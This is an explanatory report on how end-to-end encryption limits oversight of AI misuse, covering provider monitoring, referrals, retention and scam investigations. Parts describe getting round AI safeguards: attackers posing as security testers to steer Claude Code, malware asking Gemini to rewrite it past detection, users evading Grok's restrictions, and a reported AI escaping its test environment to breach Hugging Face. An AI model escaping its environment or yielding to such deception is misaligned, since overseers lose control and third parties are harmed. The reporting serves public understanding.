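# End-to-end encryption and the monitoring of AI misuse

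## What does end-to-end encryption hide, and from whom?

With end-to-end encryption (E2EE), only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to a message, so the service carrying it cannot read it. WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage all use E2EE by default, and WhatsApp alone has about three billion users. Companies that develop artificial intelligence, by contrast, can usually read their users' conversations. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on its provider's servers, where the provider can examine both questions and answers for signs of misuse. The two practices conflict when someone copies a model's answer into an encrypted chat. Since 2025 they have also conflicted within AI products, because some providers now offer conversations that they cannot read.

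### How the encryption works

Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) point out in *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* that a message from one phone to another passes through the platform, which can read all of it unless the message has further protection.

E2EE takes that ability away. The app on each phone creates a pair of keys: a public key, which locks messages, and a private key, which unlocks them. The phone sends the public key to the service, which gives it to anyone who wants to write to that user. The private key never leaves the device, as Meta (2023) explains of WhatsApp, which it owns. When Alice writes to Bob, her phone uses Bob's public key to turn the plaintext (readable content, such as text, a photograph or a spreadsheet) into ciphertext, which looks like noise. The server stores and forwards the ciphertext, and Bob's phone turns it back into plaintext. Working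 systems are more complex than this; on WhatsApp, for instance, the keys change with every message.

End-to-end encryption does more than stop outsiders from reading a message. The formal guarantee is that an outsider who knows the message's length, and has any realistic amount of computing power, cannot guess any function of its content noticeably better than by chance. For example, Knodel and colleagues note that the outsider cannot tell which letter the message begins with or whether it contains a particular word. Whether the message looks like a plan for a crime is also a function of its content, so a classifier, a program that scores content for a given kind of harm, cannot score messages on a server that holds only ciphertext.

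Ordinary encryption in transit, the kind behind the padlock in a web browser, differs from end-to-end encryption because it protects data only between a device and a company's server. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2025) explains in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* that even when the connection is encrypted, a remote machine must normally see the data unencrypted to compute on it. Every mainstream chatbot encrypts its connections in transit. This keeps out an eavesdropper on a café's wifi but hides nothing from the provider, which receives the user's messages.

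Designers of encrypted messengers assume the server itself may be hostile. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, by Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, describes the internet engineers' design for encrypted groups. It recommends sending messages over a secure connection, but their secrecy does not depend on it. Even someone in full control of the delivery server should not be able to read them.

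### What stays visible

The server's operator still has metadata, which is information about a communication other than its content, such as who communicated, when, how often, from which address and how much they sent. Green (2026) notes in *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise* that WhatsApp's encryption does not necessarily hide whom a user talks to or when. Beurdouche and colleagues warn that in group chats, the operator may also learn who belongs to the group and which devices are receiving the same message.

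Companies partly choose how much of this they keep. In response to a grand jury subpoena in California, Signal could supply only the time each account was created and the date it last connected. WhatsApp holds more. According to an FBI document from January 2021, described in Rolling Stone's *FBI Document Says the Feds Can Get Your WhatsApp Data*, WhatsApp could give investigators the source and destination of a target's messages every 15 minutes, though not the messages themselves. The interval may have changed since then.

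End-to-end encryption (E2EE) leaves content readable at both ends. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) concede in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that nothing can guarantee what happens to a message once it reaches a phone. The recipient can show it to the police. A cloud backup may hold a copy that the backup company can read. A user can also paste the message into a chatbot. Knodel and Fábrega (2025) observe in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* that this does not strictly violate E2EE, but it does give the text to an AI provider. The MLS protocol also allows encrypted groups of hundreds of thousands of people, any of whom could report what they read.

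All of this assumes that the app does what its maker claims. In May 2026, the Texas attorney general sued Meta, alleging that WhatsApp lacks the end-to-end encryption it advertises (Ars Technica, *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption*, 2026). Green had already looked at a class action with a similar charge and found no solid evidence in the complaint. He could not rule out a backdoor, since WhatsApp does not publish its source code. But the encryption happens in an app that anyone can download and take apart, and he thought that copying out everyone's messages would almost certainly leave traces there. (Green discloses that he did about two weeks' paid work for Facebook in 2016.) This is a good reason to doubt mass interception, but a weaker reason to doubt an attack on a few chosen users, which he treats separately.

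### Four situations that are easy to confuse

People use "encrypted AI" and "AI misuse on encrypted apps" for several quite different arrangements.

The most familiar case is people exchanging AI-made material in an encrypted messenger. The model may have run anywhere, and the encryption hides the messages people send afterwards. The messaging company cannot read those messages, so it cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote them.

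To its members, a semi-private channel such as a closed group, an ordinary Telegram chat or a bot looks much like an end-to-end encrypted one. Outsiders can't read the messages, but the platform technically can, and whether it does depends on policy and staffing. A channel can also lose its encryption. Bonifield (2026) reports in *Meta ai incognito chats* that Meta used to offer optional E2EE for direct messages on Instagram but has since removed it. Meta can therefore now read direct messages that users could previously have encrypted.

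In some AI services, the provider cannot read users' conversations or does not keep them. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app in May 2026. The model answers inside a sealed-off part of the server (a trusted execution environment, or TEE) that Meta says it cannot look into. Confer, a chatbot from Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, makes a similar promise. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that only the user can read the chats. Under zero data retention, an AI company discards a business customer's prompts and answers once it has processed them. The company can read the conversation while answering but cannot go back to it afterwards.

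Finally, someone can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody may download, on a home computer. No data is sent, so encryption isn't needed. Knodel and colleagues note that data processed locally stays on the device, and that the device's memory and processing power limit the user to smaller, weaker models. This limit loosens as home machines and small models improve.

### Where misuse could come to light

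AI misuse that ends in harm can pass through four stages, and different people can notice each. First, someone asks a model for help, which the AI developer may see. Second, they pass the output on, and third, they may coordinate with others about using it. The messaging company carries both kinds of message, and the other members of the chat read them. Finally, someone causes the harm, and victims, banks, hospitals or the police find out in the usual ways.

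Many cases don't involve every stage. A person acting alone has nobody to pass anything to, so only the asking and the harm remain. In a fraud, sending the message is already part of the harm, and encryption gives the wrongdoer little cover because the victim has the plaintext on their own phone and a reason to report it. Encryption gives the most cover when everyone in the chat wants to keep its contents private.

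An encrypted messenger therefore hides what people pass on and how they coordinate, but their requests to an AI remain as visible to its developer as before. A developer that keeps its logs may hold the best record of material that a messaging company later carried but couldn't read. Private AI chats and models run on users' own computers remove the developer's view of those requests. If the people involved also use an encrypted messenger, metadata may be all that any company has until the harm occurs.

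The table shows what each party can see of the activity in each channel without a participant's help or a seized device. For the companies, this covers what passes through their own servers, and for the police, what they can get by serving a legal order on a company. For a regulator, it covers routine supervision, which deals with a company's systems and reports and doesn't include a feed of individual conversations.

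| Situation | AI developer | Messaging company | Police | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made material exchanged in an E2EE messenger | Nothing | Metadata only | Metadata only | Nothing |
| Semi-private channel | Nothing | Content | Content | Nothing |
| AI conversation the provider cannot or does not keep | Metadata only | Metadata only | Metadata only | Nothing |
| Open-weight model run at home | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

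In the table's messenger row, "nothing" for the AI developer refers to the chat between people. If one of them got the material from a hosted chatbot, the developer may still have that earlier conversation. A bot in a semi-private channel may pass its users' questions to a hosted model, whose developer then receives them too. In the row for private AI conversations, "metadata only" describes a service like WhatsApp's Incognito Chat. ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026) reports Meta's claim that WhatsApp can see that someone opened the feature but not what they asked. Under zero data retention, the developer has the content for as long as it takes to answer. A standalone AI app involves no messaging company.

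The police column is the least certain. "Content" in a semi-private channel assumes that the platform has kept the messages and obeys an order to hand them over. "Metadata only" can mean two dates from Signal or a running list of contacts from WhatsApp. Police who obtain an unlocked phone, or a backup that its host can read, get content in any row where the user saved it.

### Why people disagree about it

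Governments have objected for years to encryption that stops providers from reading messages. In 2019, US Attorney General William Barr and officials from several other governments signed an open letter urging Facebook not to extend E2EE unless it built in a means of lawful access. Their complaint, as Green summarises it, is that Meta would hold great numbers of messages that nobody could reach even with a warrant. The complaint also applies to AI chats. If a provider cannot read a conversation, it cannot recognise from a user's questions that they are working towards an attack, and investigators cannot reconstruct the exchange afterwards. An attack would also hurt people who had no say in how private the chat was.

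End-to-end encryption also protects people who have done nothing wrong. Knodel and colleagues name journalists, dissidents and activists, who are safer when everybody uses encryption because using it then doesn't single them out. Patients and employees have similar reasons to want their AI chats kept private, and Meta advertises Incognito Chat for questions about health, loans and careers. For a firm, a provider that holds no readable copy is one less place from which a thief or a disloyal insider could steal its plans. Attackers have also exploited built-in access. Hackers known as Salt Typhoon got deep into American telephone networks through the wiretapping systems, an episode that Green cites as a warning.

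The guarantee of end-to-end encryption covers anything that can be computed from a message's content, so letting a server check for even one forbidden kind of message would break it. Proposals for checking content therefore place the check either with the AI provider or at the ends of the conversation, for example by having the phone inspect a message before encrypting it (client-side scanning).

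Marlinspike objects to the monitoring that AI providers already do. In October 2026 he described it as scoring everything users do for "badness" and sending the worst to human reviewers, and he called the result the largest machinery of mass surveillance in history. He would rather have the labs monitor their models, using narrow models that are each trained to spot one kind of bad behaviour. He has a product to sell, and Constantin reports the pitch along with the argument, but his description is plausible, since her outlet had found in September that contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations. Monitoring the model can catch a model that behaves badly, but it does much less about a person who misuses a well-behaved model by asking one reasonable-looking question at a time.

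## What do AI developers see on their own servers?

Anyone who uses an ordinary hosted chatbot sends readable text to its developer, whose software checks it for signs of misuse. Some conversations then go to a human reviewer. The reviewer may close the account, and in a few cases the company calls the police.

### From a message to a police referral

OpenAI's first check is automatic, with classifiers assessing text, images and audio in real time, according to the company's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). Its *Transparency & content moderation* lists other tools, including blocklists, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering) and hash-matching. Hash-matching compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images, so detecting new images requires a classifier. OpenAI also follows up reports from users and outsiders.

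When OpenAI's software detects a user who seems to be planning to harm someone else, it passes the conversation to human reviewers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes them as a small team trained in the usage policies and authorised to ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police. At the time of that statement, it did not refer users who talked of harming themselves to the police, because it considered those chats too private. It may notify parents whose account is linked to their teenager's if both the software and the reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) summarises documents in which Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes a similar mix of specialised classifiers and human review.

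Companies need human reviewers because dangerous users are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million users and 500 of them are planning an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand will flag 450 planners and about 500,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. Raising the threshold for a flag would spare many innocent people but miss more of the planners. People also have many innocent reasons to mention violence to a chatbot. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists fiction, history, politics and fear about the news.

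The last decision is whether to tell the police. OpenAI says it does so when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, is worded more broadly. It lets the company share data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. The emergency exception in its separate policy on government requests is narrower and covers imminent physical harm or death. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that these documents set out what Anthropic may do but not who decides, how quickly or at what threshold.

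### How long the record lasts

OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it or an employer's retention policy removes it. OpenAI leaves a temporary chat out of the user's history and does not train on it, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Even when a user turns off the memory feature, a safety feature may still let ChatGPT use limited context from their earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations.

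Businesses and programmers mostly use the models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of these requests for up to 30 days. The logs may include prompts, answers and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The period also varies by product. OpenAI keeps no abuse log for audio transcription, but it keeps conversations stored through one API feature until the customer deletes them. Some approved customers can have their content left out of the logs through zero data retention or a related arrangement. Even then, if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to check.

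The table compares OpenAI's current defaults with Anthropic's and Google's from late 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its privacy policy and may have changed its retention periods.

| Company | Ordinary consumer chats | Temporary chats | API requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic (late 2025) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | 30 days | Up to 30 days |
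| Google (late 2025) | 18 months, unless the user chooses another period | Up to 72 hours | 55 days |

A flag can extend these retention periods. Anthropic's 2025 terms allowed it to keep a conversation for up to two years if its classifiers marked it as a violation, and to keep the classifier's scores for up to seven. Google could keep chats for up to three years if its human reviewers had seen them. An investigator who returns after six months may therefore find the suspicious conversations but not the harmless-looking ones around them. Deleting the harmless-looking ones protects privacy, but it hinders an investigator who realizes only later how they contributed to the misuse.

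### What the checks have caught

Child sexual abuse material accounts for the largest published numbers. Between January and June 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports, about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for them, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. OpenAI explains in an earlier report on child safety that it may file several reports about the same user or image and that the total includes follow-up reports, so the figure is not a count of offenders. The center reviews the reports and passes them to the police.

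The companies also publish accounts of organised misuse, such as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* from February 2026, which covers fraud and political manipulation. One group of scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, then pressed the men to complete tasks that required large payments. Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters that OpenAI thought the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Other scammers posed as law firms, real attorneys and American law enforcement to approach people who had already lost money to fraud. OpenAI also banned an account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had been organising a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. This person's messages to ChatGPT revealed a large and well-funded operation, much of which OpenAI could not otherwise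 have seen.

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic attributed an espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The attackers told Claude the work was legitimate security testing.

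Anthropic noticed the group's suspicious activity on its own servers in mid-September 2025. It spent the next ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. Individual requests could pass for routine technical work, so investigators had to look at many of them together. This case is the best public evidence for keeping readable records. It also shows the limits of monitoring, since the attackers had already broken into some of their targets.

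Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, from the same month, describes experimental malware that sent requests to Gemini, Google's model, to rewrite the malware's code so that security software would not detect it. Google disabled the accounts and other resources connected with the malware. Because the malware itself sent the requests, Google's servers held evidence of its behaviour as well as its author's.

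There is hardly any public record of AI developers' referrals to the police. OpenAI counts the requests for data that governments send it, but that count doesn't include referrals OpenAI starts itself. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found that the criteria, volumes and error rates of referrals are almost entirely hidden from the public. Outsiders know about referrals only from cases that reached the news or the courts.

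### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, according to the authorities. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) calls it one of the worst shootings in Canadian history.

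OpenAI's systems had detected her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system sent the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her to the police, because it had found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. According to one of the lawsuits that followed, the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* recounts the Wall Street Journal's finding that employees had discussed alerting the Canadian police before deciding against it.

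After the ban, she opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but the company found her second account only after her name became public. It then shared the account with the police.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. In September, people who had been at the shooting filed thirty more complaints. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, and that the company's global affairs team, under Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the decision and denied that public relations had influenced it. In the statement Bond quotes, he did not address whether the investigators had wanted to call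 the police. They may well have wanted to, and the company could have received that recommendation and still concluded that her case fell short of its written threshold. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this yet, but a court with access to the internal messages could.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referral. O'Leary wrote that they now cover users who pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, a weapon or a time, and that OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Altman apologised to the town in April. Solomon said that OpenAI would review old flagged cases under the new standard, but a company spokesperson did not confirm this when asked, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. British Columbia was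 not satisfied and sued OpenAI in California in September, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

No one knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, but the police would have had eight months and a description of some alarming conversations to work with. The change in criteria will have effects well beyond this case, because a rule that doesn't require a target, a weapon or a time will also take in more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Lawsuits also encourage companies to report more, since a company can face dozens of them for staying silent before a shooting and has much less to fear from a needless call to the police. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that a legal duty to share information with the police would add to existing worries about surveillance. In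 *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), the law professor Michael Geist similarly asked for more openness about how companies decide, which would at least let outsiders judge whether a threshold is sensible.

### The Florida arrest

In the Florida case, Anthropic did contact the police. At about 5 a.m. on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Early the next morning she wrote that she had a new gun and called the situation a "last chance". According to the arrest report, Anthropic's monitoring system flagged the messages and, because they were so severe, sent them to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies detained the woman at home without incident. Court records list a felony charge,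 filed on 30 September, under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism.

She later said that she uses AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff. This could matter to the case because someone who writes a violent thought in a diary doesn't expect it to frighten anybody. At the time of the October reports, no court had ruled on the charge and Anthropic had not confirmed its role, so this account of events comes from the arrest report. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted it as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August.

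Another case was in San Francisco. According to Brinsa's summary of local reporting, a user told Claude on a Friday in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and told the police at nine the following Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and as of early September he faced no charges. Anthropic called the case an example of its process working as intended. It may have been, but four days is a long time to wait if a threat is real and imminent.

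In all three cases the software detected the conversation. At Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI judged that the conversation did not justify a referral to the police and banned the user, who got around the ban with a second account. In Florida, Anthropic decided that a referral was justified, and the police acted on it within days. Better classifiers wouldn't have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025, though better detection of the second account might have given it another chance to decide. In Florida and San Francisco, it is still hard to tell whether the company stopped an attack or sent the police after somebody who was venting.

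### What developers miss

A developer sees what a person types and what the model answers, but not what the person does next. OpenAI's threat report notes that misuse seldom stays on one platform, and that the Chinese influence operator used more than one company's AI models. In the dating scam, OpenAI could read the advertisements as its model wrote them, but the scammers approached their victims elsewhere. Companies can sometimes combine what they know about a case, as OpenAI and WhatsApp did with one scam. Otherwise, a developer has to guess the purpose of a text from the request for it, which is difficult when an advertisement for a fake dating service looks much like one for a real service.

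A simpler weakness of the published counts is that they include only what the companies caught. If a company bans twice as many accounts this year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have a better classifier or a stricter policy. Outsiders learn about the misses mainly after an attack, when investigators go through the attacker's chats. The second Tumbler Ridge account came to light after the shooting. Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI over an earlier attack, at Florida State University, whose accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. These cases are little help in estimating how much misuse the companies miss overall, because most misuse doesn't lead to a mass shooting.

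Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". He wants an independent authority with power over the companies. An auditor could at least sample unflagged conversations and count what the classifiers had missed, though another outsider would then be reading people's chats.

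### Would it be better to watch the models?

Moxie Marlinspike says this amounts to mass surveillance on a record scale, and part of his objection is that users don't realise what happens to their chats. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, which Constantin summarises, he said that chatbots invite confessions because they feel private, but that the chats end up in a large store of data that companies use for training and analysis. He compared talking to a chatbot to joining a huge group chat without knowing it.

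He is right about the scale. The software has to score everyone to find a few hundred dangerous people, and the woman in Florida evidently didn't think that what she told Claude might reach the sheriff. Stored conversations also have uses unrelated to safety. Christakis points out that the same conversation can be referred to the police, used as evidence in a lawsuit or stolen by a hacker. The term "mass surveillance" blurs the distinction between a program scoring a message and a person reading it, and for most users only the program will ever do either. But users can't check whether a person has read their messages, and companies publish too little for anyone else to check.

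In their defence, the companies argue that some of what they find is too serious to ignore. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has to address threats to human life while keeping its products private for hundreds of millions of users. Child abuse reports and the espionage case support her first point, because in both the developer could see something the victims couldn't, or could see it sooner.

Marlinspike's alternative is to monitor the AI instead of its users. Cowen asked whether the monitoring still counts if another AI does it, and brought up an incident in which OpenAI's AI broke out of its test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Marlinspike said it still counts. The incident suits his proposal well because the AI itself was doing the harm.

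The proposal does less against misuse by people. Nothing in the public accounts of the Florida and San Francisco cases suggests that Claude behaved badly. The evidence was in what the users wrote, which a system that ignored users would have missed. The dating scam is similar, because a model that writes a cheerful advertisement on request is working as intended. The Tumbler Ridge case is less clear. According to Michigan Public (2026), the April lawsuits allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, played a crucial role in the events. If it did, a check on the model might have led OpenAI to fix how GPT-4o responded to talk of violence, but it would not have alerted anyone to the user.

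Among deliberate misuses, monitoring the models could help most against espionage. Claude Code was carrying out much of the intrusion itself, so a monitor looking for a model that breaks into computers might have detected the attack as it happened. But the monitor would have had to examine what Claude was doing during the attackers' own sessions, which means the company would again be watching its users. If the labs ran the monitor only on test conversations before release, they could learn that Claude was too easy to fool and retrain it. That would protect everyone's privacy but leave Anthropic unaware that thirty organisations were under attack.

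As a compromise, a monitor could check each answer live, block the harmful ones and keep no record that a person could read. This would address much of Marlinspike's complaint about human reviewers and stored chats. It would stop requests that are plainly dangerous on their own, but an attack spread across hundreds of reasonable-looking requests could still get through.

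## What is known about AI misuse inside private messaging?

Nobody can count how often people misuse AI in encrypted chats, because the only readable copies of the messages are on the members' devices. Researchers rely on messages that members hand over, channels that strangers can join, and companies that see some other part of the same activity. These sources are much better at showing that a kind of misuse exists than at showing how common it is.

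### Donated chats

The simplest way to study private messages is to ask people for them. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard, who study WhatsApp in India, built a tool for this called *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024). In a comment in Nature the same year, they reported that about 1% of the viral messages they examined were AI-made content. They collected those messages before today's image and video models existed, so the share has probably risen.

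*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) gives a better idea of what such a study involves, although it covers harmful content in general. Surveyors in the northern Indian state of Uttar Pradesh approached users, explained how they would anonymise the data and asked for consent. 3,500 people donated messages from 5,953 groups. The tool collected everything posted from two months before the donation to two months after. A professional fact-checker did the labelling and classed 401 messages in 122 groups as misinformation.

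The researchers used quotas instead of a purely random sample and did not try to represent men and women in proportion. They accepted only groups with more than five members and a certain level of activity, which excludes one-to-one chats and the smallest groups. For half of the collection period, donors knew that researchers would receive what their groups posted. The largest bias probably comes from requiring consent, because someone running a fraud from his phone would refuse to donate or donate only his family group.

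### Tip lines

With a tip line, people only have to forward the messages they find suspicious. In March 2024, shortly before India's general election, an alliance of Indian fact-checkers worked with Meta to open one for suspected deepfakes. According to DT Next's *MCA, Meta partner to launch WhatsApp tipline to detect deepfakes in India*, anyone could forward an audio note or video to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit on WhatsApp and ask in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu whether AI had made it. Makwana (2024) reported in *MCA’s WhatsApp Tipline emerges as a trusted resource to combat AI-generated misinformation* that the tip line had received "hundreds of messages" two months later.

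That is very few for a country with hundreds of millions of WhatsApp users. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021) reports that a tip line for the 2019 election received 88,662 text messages and 48,978 images. But that line accepted rumours of every sort, while the deepfake unit asked only for audio and video that sounded or looked artificial. The low number could mean that few deepfakes were circulating, that few people had heard of the unit, or that the fakes were too convincing for people to suspect.

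Duplicate submissions give some indication of how widely a message spread. Only 37,823 of the texts from 2019 were distinct, so evidently many people had received the same ones. The researchers could also compare the submissions with posts from more than 5,000 public political groups on WhatsApp. Nothing similar exists for private groups, where a message reaches a tip line only if a member doubts it and forwards it there. Members of a group that enjoys a fake or agrees with it have little reason to report it.

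BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found AI-made content in 97 of its checks in 2023, 108 in 2024 and 219 in 2025 (Chowdhury, 2026, *BOOM Annual Report 2025*). The share rose from 8.35% in 2024 to 20.5% in 2025, partly because BOOM published fewer checks, about 1,070 compared with roughly 1,290. These totals depend on what editors choose to check and aren't limited to WhatsApp. Even so, the doubling in one year suggests that AI-made content has risen above its 2023 level.

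### Telegram bots and closed forums

Outsiders can join many semi-private channels and read what members post. Much of the research on these channels concerns "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of someone into a fake nude. On Telegram, the tool is often a bot, an automated account that users send pictures to. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the communities behind such images, cites a January 2026 Guardian investigation that put the number of people creating deepfake nudes on Telegram in the millions. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies involved, cites a 404 Media report on a Telegram channel whose members repeatedly got around the restrictions on xAI's model Grok. Because Grok is a hosted model, xAI could have seen those requests.

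"Millions" of users is a large number even if many of them tried a tool once out of curiosity. But a count of users is weak evidence of how many people they depicted or how many of the images they passed on.

The best recent evidence about victims comes from a public site. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a 4chan board where people request and supply sexual fakes. The researchers ran the images through one detector for wholly synthetic pictures and another for photographs in which only parts of the body had been changed. They couldn't check all 8,203 videos by hand, so they treated every video they managed to process as AI-made because they judged the exceptions negligible. They describe a shift from celebrities towards ordinary people, which they think earlier research overlooked because ordinary victims are scattered, their images don't spread far and the public pays little attention.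 These problems should be worse in private chats, where a fake of a classmate might reach a dozen people and never be seen by a researcher.

Sellers also use such channels to advertise AI services to criminals. These advertisements are evidence that someone is trying to sell a service, but only testing can establish whether it works, and sellers have every reason to exaggerate their sales. Researchers also see mainly the sellers who recruit strangers, so their counts miss groups that admit only people their members already trust.

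### The scam centre that texted an investigator

In 2025, scammers sent a text message offering easy, well-paid work to apparently random British mobile numbers. One belonged to an OpenAI investigator. *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes what OpenAI found when it compared the message with activity on its own servers.

ChatGPT had written the text. The accounts responsible probably belonged to people in Cambodia, who used it mainly to translate between Chinese and languages such as English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. A scammer would paste in a target's message, read it in Chinese, write a reply and have ChatGPT translate it into the target's language. OpenAI therefore held readable copies of both sides of conversations in other companies' apps.

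The text message directed people to WhatsApp, where the scammers passed them on to a "mentor" on Telegram. The mentor had them like videos on TikTok. Some offers promised more than $5 per like, although OpenAI found sellers elsewhere charging less than $10 for a thousand likes. The scammers told each target how much they had supposedly earned, then asked for a deposit in cryptocurrency before the next task. In one Telegram message, they asked for £20. They told other targets about a scooter rental scheme or investments.

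Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) announced that WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI had disrupted the operation and linked it to a scam centre in Cambodia. Meta said scammers move people between apps so that each service sees only a small part of the fraud. The table combines what the companies disclosed with what each kind of service can normally see.

| Step | OpenAI's view | The other service's view |
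|---|---|---|
| Text message offering work | The request to ChatGPT, and the copy on its investigator's phone | Phone network: the text |
| First messages on WhatsApp | Only the investigator's copy, since ChatGPT apparently did not write them | WhatsApp: accounts, metadata and anything a recipient reported |
| "Mentor" on Telegram | Messages that the scammers had ChatGPT write or translate | Telegram: the content, if this was an ordinary chat |
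| Liking TikTok videos | Translated talk about the tasks | TikTok: the likes |
| Deposit in cryptocurrency | Demands for money, and targets' demands for refunds | Payment service: the transfer |

The evidence in the WhatsApp row is weak. The scammers didn't need ChatGPT for their opening messages because they could send the same stock phrases to everyone, and OpenAI saw that stage only through a person they had texted. OpenAI could not determine how many people had paid, but it knew some had because they wanted their money back.

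Meta also announced that WhatsApp had banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. The figure counts accounts rather than scams, whether or not AI was involved. Clair Deevy of WhatsApp told reporters that the company had disabled accounts before the criminals could use them, according to The Star's *Meta says working to thwart WhatsApp scammers* (2025). Such early bans are a good sign for prevention but don't help measure harm.

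Later cases follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes WhatsApp groups in which about half a dozen accounts discussed their investments, one posing as the expert and the rest as investors of varying confidence. The scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. OpenAI had the script for what looked to a target like a lively group. When WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers told their targets that a jealous competitor had made false reports. OpenAI learned of this operation, too, from a text message to one of its investigators.

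In 2026, WhatsApp gave OpenAI a lead on another network in Cambodia, which used ChatGPT for false romances, investment fraud, gambling and impersonating the police. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) estimates from the scammers' messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The scammers mentioned individual losses of thousands of dollars, which OpenAI could not confirm.

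These investigations give the fullest picture of how AI misuse and private messaging are connected, but they are more likely to detect some criminals than others. The scammers used a model hosted by a company that investigates misuse, and they messaged so many strangers that they twice reached the company's own staff. A fraudster who ran a model at home and spent months on one carefully chosen victim would have avoided both routes to detection.

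In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as others were using it to carry them out. If both figures are right, scammers were using it at least several hundred thousand times a month. OpenAI did not explain how it made the estimate, and one fraud can involve hundreds of translations, so the number of victims cannot be inferred from the number of uses.

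### What happened when Meta encrypted Messenger

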